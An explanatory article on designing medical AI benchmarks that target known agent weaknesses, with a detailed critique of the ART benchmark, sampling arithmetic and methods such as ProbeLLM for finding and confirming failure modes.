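# Building Medical AI Benchmarks Around Known Reasoning Weaknesses

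## What failure-targeted tasks are and why they are built

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, with fixed problems and a fixed scoring method so that people can compare different systems. Most medical benchmarks are meant to cover a field evenly, much like a licensing examination. A failure-targeted task is instead designed to trigger a weakness that researchers have already documented in AI systems. ART, a 2026 benchmark for AI systems that work in health records, is one example.

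Researchers build failure-targeted tasks because the best medical AI systems now complete nearly all the routine record-keeping tasks set for them. The remaining mistakes are often too rare for an evenly drawn sample to catch, but a rare mistake in a drug order can still injure a patient.

### Tasks, agents and health records

Each problem in a benchmark is a task, and a person or a program grades the response against the reference answers in an answer key. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter. An agent's task needs a more elaborate key because an agent is a language model that acts through tools, whereas a chatbot returns text. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that fetch a patient's data, reason about them and enter orders for tests and medicines. The key for such a task has to specify which orders should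 and should not exist when the agent has finished.

Agents in medicine do this work in an electronic health record (EHR), the database where a hospital keeps a patient's results, diagnoses, medicines, notes and orders. They reach it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard interface for reading and writing health records. FHIR has a separate form for each kind of information, such as "Observation" for a laboratory result, "MedicationRequest" for a drug order and "ServiceRequest" for a test order. Software sends a GET request to read one of these and a POST request to create one. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) chose FHIR for the *PhysicianBench* test environment because the large vendors of record systems, including Epic and Oracle Health, support it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), which contains 2,931 questions from clinicians, notes that the shared format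 also makes it possible to develop one model for many hospitals.

In one real task, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium and "pair this order" with a blood test at 8 the next morning. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get orders for 30 mEq of potassium and a blood test, while a patient at 4.1 should get neither.

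*MedAgentBench v2* describes how Chen, Postelnik and colleagues' agent ordered a morning blood test for patients whose potassium was normal. The agent had applied the condition "if low" to the potassium replacement but not to the test. The researchers call this incorrect bracketing of conditional logic and describe it as common in agents based on language models. This is an example of a failure mode, meaning a recurring kind of error with a describable trigger, rather than an isolated wrong answer. The trigger here is an instruction in which one condition governs two actions.

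To target this failure, a test-maker could write a few dozen instructions of the same form about different drugs and tests, and choose patients for whom the condition is false. The test-maker would also have to drop the phrase "pair this order", because Chen, Postelnik and colleagues concede that a human might misunderstand it too.

### MedAgentBench, the common starting point

The potassium task comes from MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025. It is the point of comparison for many later benchmarks for agents in health records. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks from 10 templates, each a type of request repeated with different patients. The simulated record system holds 100 patient profiles with 785,000 entries. Some tasks need one look-up, while others require the agent to find a result, apply a dosing guideline and place an order.

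At launch, the best of twelve models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 209 of the 300 tasks (69.67%). *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 39 medical benchmarks, reports a 95% confidence interval of 64.2% to 74.6% for that score.

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues have since beaten that score by rewriting the agent's instructions and giving it better tools, including a calculator. Their agent, running on GPT-4.1, reached 91%. In July, *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialised health-care model alongside three general ones. In August, Elon Musk announced an even higher score, which Jin (2026) reported for the Russian technology site iXBT in *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска обошел GPT-5.6 Sol и всех остальных конкурентов*.

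| Date | System | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, launch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 with redesigned tools | 91.0% | Chen, Postelnik and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Cura 1T | 94.0% | Chen, Qi and colleagues |
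| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | Jin |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 95.9% | Jin |

The teams connected their models to the record system in different ways, so a gap of a point or two between rows means little, but the overall trend is clearly upward. A model that scores 95.9% fails only about a dozen of the 300 tasks.

A percentage score also doesn't show why the agent failed a task, and technical failures lower it as much as errors in medical reasoning do. In the original set-up, the agent had to write raw web requests and often got the syntax wrong. Chen, Qi and colleagues found that their starting model, Kimi-K2.6, often chose the right clinical action but then produced an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. In the runs by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, each search returned at most 200 items while the grading program checked up to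 5,000, so the agent may have failed some tasks because it never received the data it needed.

A high score on MedAgentBench also does not carry over to harder work. GPT-5.5 scores 89.4% on MedAgentBench but only 46.3% on PhysicianBench, by Liu and colleagues, where it leads the leaderboard and takes about 42 turns per task. Lengthening tasks is a sensible way to make a test harder, but it doesn't target a specific weakness, because an agent can fail for many reasons over 42 turns. Designers of failure-targeted tasks try to keep everything easy except the one step under test, so that a wrong result points to one cause. Kameron Black, a physician who worked on MedAgentBench, told Stanford HAI that before anyone uses these agents "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". A benchmark that samples tasks evenly is good at measuring how often errors occur, at least common ones,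 but poor at identifying their type.

### Why an even sample misses rare failures

Suppose that a trigger occurs in 0.5% of ordinary tasks, or one in 200. A benchmark of 300 tasks drawn at random will contain 300 × 0.005 = 1.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is the chance of missing 300 times in a row:

(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

So 22% of such benchmarks would not contain the trigger at all, and another 34% would contain it exactly once. A trigger also does not produce a failure every time. If the agent fails on half the tasks that contain it, the chance of seeing no such failure in the benchmark rises to (1 − 0.0025)³⁰⁰, or 47%.

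Even when the trigger appears, the score hardly changes. An agent that failed every triggered task would lose half a percentage point on average, while chance alone can shift a score of 94% on 300 tasks by up to 2.7 points either way (the 95% margin of error). But a hospital that gave the agent 2,000 requests a day would encounter the trigger about ten times daily.

Templates make failures easier to miss, because the calculation assumes 300 independent draws and a benchmark like MedAgentBench has only ten kinds of request. If the wording of the request triggers the failure, there are only ten draws, and the chance of missing it is 0.995¹⁰, about 95%. If the patient's data triggers it, varying the patients does help. For example, one MedAgentBench template asks for the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and for a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some patients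 have no HbA1c result. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues saw their agent order the test for some of these patients and not for others, though they attribute this to the instruction, which does not cover the case.

Drawing enough random tasks to measure how often a model fails on the trigger would take a lot of doctors' time. A set needs 598 random tasks to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and 6,000 to include it thirty times on average. Thirty is about the minimum for a rough failure rate. Physicians need roughly 5 to 10 minutes for each question in the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a carefully made set of 308, according to Gong and colleagues. At that pace, one doctor would spend 500 to 1,000 hours on 6,000 tasks, but at most five hours on thirty targeted ones. Makers of very large benchmarks tend to use less of doctors' time. MedBench-Platform, for example, has 300,901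 questions and relies mainly on automated checks.

### What targeting costs

A failure-targeted benchmark score does not estimate everyday performance. Suppose an agent fails half of the tasks that contain the trigger and 5% of the rest. It scores 50% on the targeted benchmark, but if the trigger appears in about 0.4% of ordinary tasks, it would complete 94.8% of ordinary work. Both figures are correct, but quoting the first as a measure of general competence misleads readers. Estimating everyday performance from the targeted score requires knowing how common the trigger is in practice.

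Gong and colleagues rated benchmarks partly on whether their questions represent the breadth of practice their makers claim to evaluate, and on whether the makers justified and documented how they chose those questions. A targeted benchmark can meet both standards, despite its narrow scope, if its makers claim to measure only one named weakness.

A more serious limit is that people can target only weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. Researchers found the potassium error in an ordinary benchmark, when they read through the failures of an agent that was doing well overall. Targeted tasks cannot replace the broad testing that first reveals such weaknesses.

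Results from targeted tests also go out of date. Chen, Qi and colleagues used an automated loop that sorted their model's benchmark failures into types and generated new training examples for each type. One round, aimed at malformed orders, raised the MedAgentBench score from 84.7% to 94.3%. Because developers look for weaknesses in order to fix them, a hospital may not be able to use the failure rate of last year's model to judge this year's.

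### Earlier forms of the idea

Medical examiners used failure-targeted questions before AI researchers did. Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed "key features" questions in the 1980s. After building such an examination for the Medical Council of Canada, they and Tim Allen set out the method in *Developing Key-Feature Problems and Examinations to Assess Clinical Decision-Making Skills* (1995). A key feature is a critical step in resolving a clinical problem, particularly one where candidates are most likely to err. Examiners ask only about these steps, which leaves time for many more cases.

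Software testers use a similar method called boundary-value testing, which Glenford Myers described in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, by writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to", so testers pick inputs at the edge and just to either side of it. For a program that orders potassium when a patient's level is below 3.5, they would try 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 before 2.9 or 4.4.

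Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh brought this way of working to language models in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (2020). With CheckList, testers name the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and write many small tests for each. Some tests change one detail of a sentence and check whether the output changes as it should. In their user study, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The models they tested had scored well on standard benchmarks.

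### The order of work

Building a failure-targeted medical benchmark takes seven steps:

1. Find a weakness, and confirm that it is a recurring failure mode and not a formatting fault or an ambiguous question.
2. Design a task form that isolates it, so that an agent without the weakness would succeed.
3. Draft the tasks in quantity, usually with a language model.
4. Fix the answer key, including the actions that the agent must not take.
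5. Have clinicians review the tasks and the answers.
6. Check the tasks against real practice, to learn whether such cases arise and how often.
7. Score the systems, and report the result as a failure rate under the trigger.

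## A complete example: the ART benchmark

ART, short for "Action-based Reasoning Task benchmarking", consists of 600 tasks. Three researchers at the data company Centific built it and presented it in January 2026 at a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference. In *ART*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, mostly test whether an agent can look things up, and that none targets known weaknesses. A later count supports the first criticism. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) reports that only three of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks require the agent to order a medicine.

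The ART paper covers nearly every step from a known reasoning weakness to a benchmark score, and it is short enough to follow from start to finish. It also has gaps and one passage that contradicts the rest of the paper, so reading it is good practice for anyone who has to judge a benchmark of this kind.

### Three categories of failure

Mantravadi and colleagues first compared agents' answers to MedAgentBench tasks with the reference answers, then sorted the errors into three categories.

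In a retrieval failure, the agent does not find a laboratory result or picks the wrong one. Some agents reported that a patient had no recent potassium level when the record contained one, probably because of a faulty time filter or an incomplete search. Others returned an out-of-date value, which can happen when an agent takes the first search result without having the server sort the results by date.

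Aggregation errors occur when an agent has to combine several results, for example to find a patient's average glucose over the last 24 hours. The agents often had the right records but calculated the wrong average, because they left out some readings or made an arithmetic mistake.

The third category, thresholds and conditional logic, requires the agent to compare a value with a limit and then act or refrain from acting. The evidence for it is nine potassium-replacement cases in which agents called a value "not low" although the reference answer was to treat. These cases are puzzling, for reasons given at the end of this section.

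The researchers also saw differences in format, such as a full timestamp where the reference had only a date. They did not count these as reasoning errors.

The only count in the analysis is nine. Mantravadi and colleagues call the three categories dominant, but they do not name the agents they examined or report how many answers they read or how often each kind of error occurred. A reader cannot tell whether aggregation errors made up half of all failures or a twentieth.

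### From patient records to tasks

The pipeline has four stages: scenario identification, task generation, quality audit and evaluation. It used 50,000 observation records from 695 patients. In the first stage, the researchers searched these records for patients whose data should trigger each type of failure.

| Category | Records selected | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Three or fewer measurements in total; several readings within 2 hours; or readings at the 23-to-25-hour boundary | All 11 |
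| Aggregation | A recent 24-hour window with at least three measurements | Glucose, potassium, sodium |
| Threshold and conditional logic | Values from seven ranges, from critically low to critically high | Haemoglobin, haematocrit, creatinine |

The 11 tests are calcium, chloride, creatinine, prothrombin time (a measure of clotting), total protein, glucose, potassium, magnesium, sodium, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells).

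Mantravadi and colleagues do not explain the retrieval rules individually, but the purpose of each is fairly easy to infer. If a patient's only calcium result is eight months old, an agent that searches only the last month will wrongly report that there is none. Several readings within two hours reveal whether an agent sorts by time. The 23-to-25-hour rule is boundary-value testing. For a question about the last 24 hours, the agent must include a reading from 23 hours and 50 minutes ago but exclude one from 24 hours and 10 minutes ago.

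This last rule matters only if the question mentions 24 hours. The paper's example of a retrieval task asks for a patient's latest prothrombin time, so the boundary makes no difference there. The rule would have been more useful for the aggregation tasks, whose selection rule requires at least three readings in the window but does not require one near its edge. Suppose a patient has glucose readings of 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL inside the window and one of 300 just outside it. The correct average is 110, but an agent that includes the fourth reading will report 157.5.

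For the threshold tasks, the researchers chose tests whose normal range depends on the patient's age or sex, so that the agent has to apply the right range. The seven value ranges are critically low, low, borderline low, normal, borderline high, high and critically high. The finished set must include tests other than the three named in the rule, because the two threshold tasks shown in the paper are about potassium and magnesium.

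In the second stage, language models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 write only the instructions, and the patient data come unchanged from the record. For example, one patient had a potassium level of 3.0 mEq/L on 13 November 2023. From this record, GPT-4o-mini produced "Review patient X's recent potassium" and "Check if patient X needs electrolyte replacement".

This division of labour prevents the drafting model from inventing a laboratory result and lets the researchers compute the numerical answer from the database. But the wording can change the task as well as its style. The first of those two instructions is to check a number, and the second is to make a clinical decision, so an answer key that fits one may not fit the other, even for the same patient and result.

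The stage produced 200 tasks for each category. Each task has four fields:

- **Instruction:** what the agent has to do, such as computing an average glucose over the last 24 hours.
- **Context:** the patient's age and sex, and details of the record system such as the code for the laboratory test.
- **Ground truth:** the correct response from the record, such as 93.0 mg/dL.
- **Evaluation patient MRN:** an anonymised medical record number that links the task to a patient.

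In the third stage, the audit, a program checks that the values, time windows and thresholds in each task match the source record, and clinical experts check some of the tasks for relevance and logic. In the fourth stage, the agents attempt the tasks in MedAgentBench's test environment, starting each one with no memory of the others. A program passes an answer only if it matches the key exactly.

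### The results

Mantravadi and colleagues tested two models on the 200 tasks in each category.

| Category | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original prompt | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, prompt with "sort by date" | 100% | 100% |
| Aggregation over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Threshold and conditional logic | 32% | 38% |

Telling the agents to sort by date removed every retrieval failure, which suggests that the failures came from a missing search instruction rather than an inability to reason. A third of the benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes the two models.

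Aggregation separates the models best, but the scores may partly reflect the tools. In MedAgentBench's standard set-up, as Ghafouri describes it, an agent can read from the record, write to it or finish, but it has no calculator. When Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave their own agent a calculator, its success at averaging vital signs rose markedly. Mantravadi and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the gaps they found come from the models or from poor use of tools.

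On threshold tasks the two models are only 12 tasks apart out of 200, a difference that chance could explain.

Both models were already old when ART appeared. The researchers cite the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini dates from the same summer. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on ART's own tasks. The closest evidence is in *MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026), which extended MedAgentBench to 32 kinds of request. A small 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, still made one of ART's aggregation errors. When asked for a patient's average glucose over the last 24 hours, it averaged the past year's readings. It completed 60% of these tasks on its own and 90% with a written procedure that specified the time window.

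Wang and colleagues also gave much larger models written procedures based on the models' own failures. Success rates rose by 16.8 percentage points for GPT-6.1-Sol and by 23.7 for Claude Sonnet 5, so each model must have failed at least that share of the tasks without the procedures. Some of those failures may fall outside ART's three categories. ART's percentages should be read as results for 2024 models.

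### A correct decision marked wrong

The paper includes the full text of one threshold task, along with an agent's response. The agent must find a 67-year-old man's latest magnesium level and order an intravenous replacement "if clinically low". In the answer key, the level is 1.8 mg/dL and the lower limit is 1.7 mg/dL, so the agent should not order a replacement.

The agent searched the record, sorted the results and found the 1.8. It replied that this was within the normal range of 1.7 to 2.2 and that replacement was not indicated. This decision is correct and based on the same limit as the answer key, but the log labels the response "completedIncorrect".

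Mantravadi and colleagues do not comment on the label. The most likely cause is the exact-match rule, since the key is the pair [1.8, false] and the agent answered with a sentence. Neither the instruction nor the context specifies that format. The researchers warn that exact matching can pass an agent that reached the right value by faulty steps. Their example suggests that it can also fail an agent that did everything right.

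The scores give some reason to suspect that this was not rare, though one example cannot show how often it happened. Suppose the threshold tasks were spread evenly over the seven value ranges, and a borderline value called for no order, as it does here. At least three ranges (normal and the two borderline ones) would then need no action, so an agent that read every value correctly and never ordered anything would pass at least 3/7 of the tasks, or 43%. Both models scored below that. Either they ordered treatment for many patients who did not need it, or the grading program rejected many correct decisions. The paper does not report how the tasks were spread or break down the errors, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

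The magnesium task is also flawed because its context states that the patient needs magnesium "if below threshold" without giving the threshold, and medical sources disagree about it. The limit is 1.8 mg/dL in Lewis's *Hypomagnesemia* (2025), a Merck Manual article, and 1.46 in StatPearls, an online medical reference. On an order form from the hospital group PeaceHealth (2025), dosing begins at a level of 1.7. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues define "low" as below 1.5 in a sample note for their agent's memory.

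| Source | Magnesium that counts as low (mg/dL) | Patient at 1.6 | Patient at 2.0–2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Below 1.8 | Low | Not low |
| PeaceHealth | 1.7 or less | Low | Not low |
| Mantravadi and colleagues | Below 1.7 | Low | Not low |
| Chen, Postelnik and colleagues | Below 1.5 | Not low | Not low |
| StatPearls | Below 1.46 | Not low | Not low |

The patient at 1.8 happens to be safe under all five limits. If the value were 1.6, an agent could follow a reputable reference and still fail the task. A test-maker who wants to know whether an agent can apply a threshold should state the threshold, because otherwise the task tests whether the agent guesses the hospital's rule.

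Written rules help but do not remove all disagreement. For *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint on potassium dosing, a panel of clinicians wrote 20 cases and a set of dosing principles. GPT-5-Chat's average accuracy was 45% without the principles and 65% with them. When 54 outside clinicians reviewed the recommended treatment, they agreed with it at least somewhat in only 66.8% of the cases they evaluated.

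### Reviewers, "projected" scores and the source of the data

The abstract describes ART's tasks as "clinically validated". According to the body of the paper, clinical experts looked at a "representative subset" during the initial phase. Mantravadi and colleagues do not give the number of experts, their specialties or the size of the subset. They also do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, or how many tasks the experts rejected or corrected. If the experts checked 30 tasks out of 600, for instance, the other 570 would have been checked only by the automatic audit. That audit can confirm that a magnesium level of 1.8 is in the record, but not that 1.7 is a sensible limit or that a doctor would ever give the instruction.

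For later versions, the researchers plan to have medical language models review tasks first and to send a task to a human expert when the model's confidence is 0.6 or lower. This would save clinicians' time, but a model that is confidently wrong would approve a bad task without a human seeing it.

It is also unclear how many tasks the two models attempted. The abstract describes an evaluation on 600 tasks, but the results section gives a "projected" success rate on an "extended set" of 200 tasks per category. "Projected" may just be loose wording, or the researchers may have run a smaller set and extrapolated. The four final scores below 100% are 28%, 64%, 32% and 38%. A run of 50 tasks per category would produce even whole numbers like these, but 200 tasks could produce them too, so this is only weak evidence of a smaller run. The number of tasks matters because 19 correct answers out of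 50 would be much weaker evidence than 76 out of 200. The researchers could settle the question by releasing the results for each task.

Mantravadi and colleagues acknowledge that all the data come from one institution and that the results may not carry over to other record systems, coding standards or laboratory tests. The sample record number in their description of a task, S6330912, also appears in the instructions that Chen, Postelnik and colleagues wrote for their MedAgentBench agent. ART therefore seems to share at least some patients with the benchmark whose failures inspired it. Such data are acceptable for testing whether a failure recurs under new wording, but they provide weaker evidence that the failure would recur with other patients elsewhere.

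### The potassium passage

The paper's description of the nine cases in the threshold category contains an error. Mantravadi and colleagues write that agents misclassified "borderline values (2.0–2.2 mg/dL)" of potassium as not low, although replacement was warranted. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure potassium in mEq/L and give a normal range of 3.5 to 5.5. What the nine cases show about the agents depends on which part of the description is wrong.

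Taken literally, these potassium values cannot be borderline. One mEq/L of potassium equals 3.91 mg/dL, so 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL is about 0.51 to 0.56 mEq/L, roughly a seventh of the lower limit of normal.

Suppose instead that the numbers are right and the unit should be mEq/L. Then the patients had dangerously low potassium, and the agents made a grave error. The dosing rule in MedAgentBench's potassium task calls for 150 mEq at a level of 2.0 and 130 mEq at 2.2. Houston Methodist's hospital protocol, *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), calls for 40 mEq at any level below 3.0 and requires notifying the responsible clinician by phone. The doses differ greatly, but both rules require treatment.

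In that case, "borderline" is the wrong word, because a potassium of 2.0 is well below 3.5. An agent that calls it "not low" may have used the wrong reference range or confused potassium with another substance. Tasks that only test values near 3.5 could miss this failure.

The values could instead be magnesium levels. MedAgentBench also has a magnesium-replacement task, and American hospitals usually report magnesium in mg/dL. A level of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL is not low under any of the five limits in the table above, including the 1.7 in ART's answer key. If they are magnesium levels, the agents were right to withhold treatment, and the researchers recorded nine correct decisions as failures.

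Neither reading explains the whole sentence. If the value is magnesium, the unit makes sense, but it is unclear why the reference answer was replacement. Potassium in mEq/L would explain the replacement but not the stated unit or the word "borderline". The number of cases is also hard to explain, because only three of MedAgentBench's original tasks require a medication order. The nine cases in which treatment was truly due therefore cannot all be different tasks from that set. They could be the same few tasks attempted by several agents or in several runs.

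The confusion undermines the evidence that threshold errors were a recurring weakness, but it does not by itself invalidate ART's 200 threshold tasks, which the researchers built from patient records under separate selection rules. The nine patient numbers, with the name of the laboratory test beside each value, would resolve the confusion.

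## Finding a weakness and confirming what it is

A list of wrong answers proves little, as ART's nine puzzling potassium cases show. Before building tasks around a failure mode, a test-maker needs to know which step went wrong, what triggered the error, how often it happens and whether the model caused it.

### From wrong answers to a failure mode

Finding a weakness starts with collecting runs. A run is the full record of one attempt at a task, including everything the model wrote, every request it sent and every reply. Some runs fail only because a server timed out, and these provide no evidence about the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes them before labelling begins. Successful runs are worth keeping because an agent can make an error and correct it later. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) includes them in its analysis of 12,096 runs by health-record agents.

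Next, the test-maker finds the first wrong step in each run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They count a step as an error if the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading, the decision is wrong on the evidence the agent has at that point, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By this definition, an agent that searches a health record without sorting the results makes a mistake only when it assumes the first result is the latest. Two annotators working separately agreed well on where the first mistake was (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

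Later mistakes often follow from the first. In the software-engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of those were new errors. A test-maker who counted every mistake equally might write tasks about invalid commands when the cause was a false assumption several steps earlier. The method does not suit every run, because about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

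Language models are poor at finding the first mistake in long runs. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested located it in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Models do better when a task has a few fixed steps, as in MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient note and calculates one of 55 clinical scores. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with experts on 78% to 98% of verdicts, depending on the step, while the experts agreed with each other on 85% to 96%.

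The test-maker then groups the first errors. *Fine-MFA* (2026) gives each error one label for where it arose and another for how. If an agent finds the right row of a worksheet but reads a grade B as an A, the first label is its description of the worksheet and the second is misreading. Building a test requires a third label for what triggered the error in the instruction or the data. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-Complex*, analysed more than 3,800 failed runs by health-record agents and found mainly faulty database queries, failed look-ups of medical codes and misunderstood questions. These categories help a developer decide what to repair, but a test-maker cannot write a task for "misunderstood question" without knowing which questions agents misunderstand.

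Broad error categories are more reliable than detailed ones. When two language models sorted the mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' runs, they agreed fairly well on ten families of error (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the detailed categories within them (0.30). This calls for caution about *LiveMedBench* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 to sort each model's 100 lowest-scoring answers into seven causes. For leading models, it attributed 35–48% of these answers to neglect of the patient's context and no more than about 8% to gaps in knowledge. These figures can help researchers decide which weaknesses to investigate, but they do not establish a failure mode.

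An agent that repeats one faulty search five times has made one error, and *EHR-RobustGym* counts it once. The test-maker also needs to count the runs in which the trigger was present and the agent succeeded, because nine failures are much more alarming if the trigger appeared in ten runs than if it appeared in 200.

Some failures are due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which should make a model pick its most likely output every time. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at that setting. Health-record agents also vary. For nearly all the models that Qiao and colleagues tested, fewer than half of the tasks were solved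 on all four attempts.

Repeating the runs helps separate stable failures from bad luck. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) takes one model's identical low scores on three runs of a task as a sign of a stable failure. But three failures in a row can still be luck. An agent with a 30% chance of failing any given task will fail all three runs on 0.3³ = 2.7% of tasks, or about eight in a benchmark of 300. The evidence is more convincing if the agent keeps failing on several different tasks that share a trigger but rarely fails on matched tasks without it.

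### A worked entry

The last step is to write the failure mode as a statement that a new experiment could prove wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, describes one case in enough detail to serve as an example. A patient note gives a 51-year-old man's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit on 28 July 2016 and 2.0 at an emergency admission on 3 August. The task is to estimate his creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for men is:

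(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

The man weighs 49 kg, so the admission value gives (89 × 49) ÷ (72 × 2.0) = 30.3 mL/min. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the outpatient value, which gives 60.6 mL/min, twice the correct estimate of his kidney function.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The note gives two results for one test, from an outpatient visit and a later emergency admission |
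| First wrong step | The model takes the outpatient result |
| Consequence | A clearance of 60.6 mL/min instead of 30.3 |
| Evidence so far | One case in full; Krohn-Grimberghe describes the error as frequent but gives no count |
| Other possible cause | The original prompt template does not specify which visit to use |
| Control case | The same note without the outpatient creatinine |
| Testable statement | Given the formula and told to use the first emergency or inpatient admission, the model takes the outpatient result in at least 20% of runs on 30 such notes, and gets the creatinine wrong in under 5% of runs on the controls |

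The 20% and 5% are illustrative, but a test-maker should fix such limits before running anything.

Krohn-Grimberghe asked GLM-4.7 when the patient was first admitted, and it named the outpatient visit. It had found both visits but mistaken the earlier one for an admission. This suggests that the model confuses outpatient visits with admissions, but the missing instruction could explain the original error just as well, so the statement in the table includes the instruction.

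### Where to look for weaknesses

Logs from an existing benchmark are the easiest place to start, as ART's makers did, because the tasks already have reference answers. But the logs contain only the kinds of request that the benchmark's makers thought of, and a task that models keep failing may itself be flawed. Four strong model configurations all failed the same 954 of EHR-Complex's 3,915 test tasks. Qiao and colleagues had experts review 500 of these, and the experts found 95% valid. MedCalc-Bench did much worse on a similar check, Krohn-Grimberghe's audit, in which only 29 of the 58 questions that both models got wrong looked like genuine model errors.

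Doctors who read models' answers to real questions can spot problems that no benchmark covers, as oncologists did in the pilot study for Cancer-Myth, a benchmark of cancer patients' questions. Doctors' time is expensive, and a small group of them will miss problems outside its specialty.

Test-makers can draw on reasoning weaknesses that cognitive psychologists have documented in people, along with the experiments that provoke them. In 1942, Abraham Luchins showed that people who had solved several water-measuring puzzles by one long method often kept using it when a much shorter one would do. A medical version could describe a textbook illness and add one detail that rules out the usual treatment. These experiments already include a trigger and a control, but a language model may not share the human weakness, so the test-maker still has to check whether it does.

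A program can also search for failures by itself, trying thousands of questions that no person would have time to write.

### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example of automated search. The method writes questions, checks a target model's answers and uses the results to choose the next question. It builds a tree in which each node is a question the model has already answered, and each branch leads to a new question based on that one.

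1. ProbeLLM puts questions from an existing benchmark to the target model until it has collected some failures, which become the starting points.
2. It chooses between two kinds of search. "Macro" search looks for failures on new topics, and "Micro" search looks for more failures close to a known one.
3. It picks an earlier question to branch from, favouring those that have led to many failures and those it has seldom tried.
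4. A drafting model writes a new question. In Macro search, it sees a sample of earlier questions and has to find a different topic. In Micro search, it changes names or details in the chosen question.
5. The drafting model uses web search and Python code to work out or check the reference answer. The target model then answers, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference.
6. ProbeLLM updates the counts along the branch and starts again.

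The choice in step 3 depends on a score for each earlier question:

score = failures ÷ tries + β × √(ln(parent's tries) ÷ tries)

The first part rises with the failure rate. The second, weighted by β, is larger for questions with fewer tries. Suppose β is 1 and the parent has 12 tries. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. ProbeLLM branches from the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because two tries reveal little.

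To group the failures, GPT-5.2 first describes each error in words. Another model turns the question and the error description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and a clustering program finds the dense groups. Clustering on the question alone would mostly sort failures by topic. Finally, a language model describes what the failures in each group have in common. It receives typical failures from the middle of the group, and failures from the edge paired with similar questions that the target model got right. These pairs help keep the group description from becoming too broad.

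Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models, generating 100 questions from each of five general benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B got 71–90% of the questions wrong, compared with 38–67% for questions from an earlier method, AutoDetect. ProbeLLM sorted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures into 11 groups, whereas the original benchmark questions yielded only two. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average, so testing one model on all 500 cost under $50.

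As with any targeted test, these error rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. In the five models for which the researchers report it, 32–50% of failures fitted no group and remained unexplained. Some reference answers may also be wrong. Five computer-science students checked a sample and approved 93.6% of the answers. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions. If about 6% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, roughly a fifth of its apparent failures would be due to wrong reference answers.

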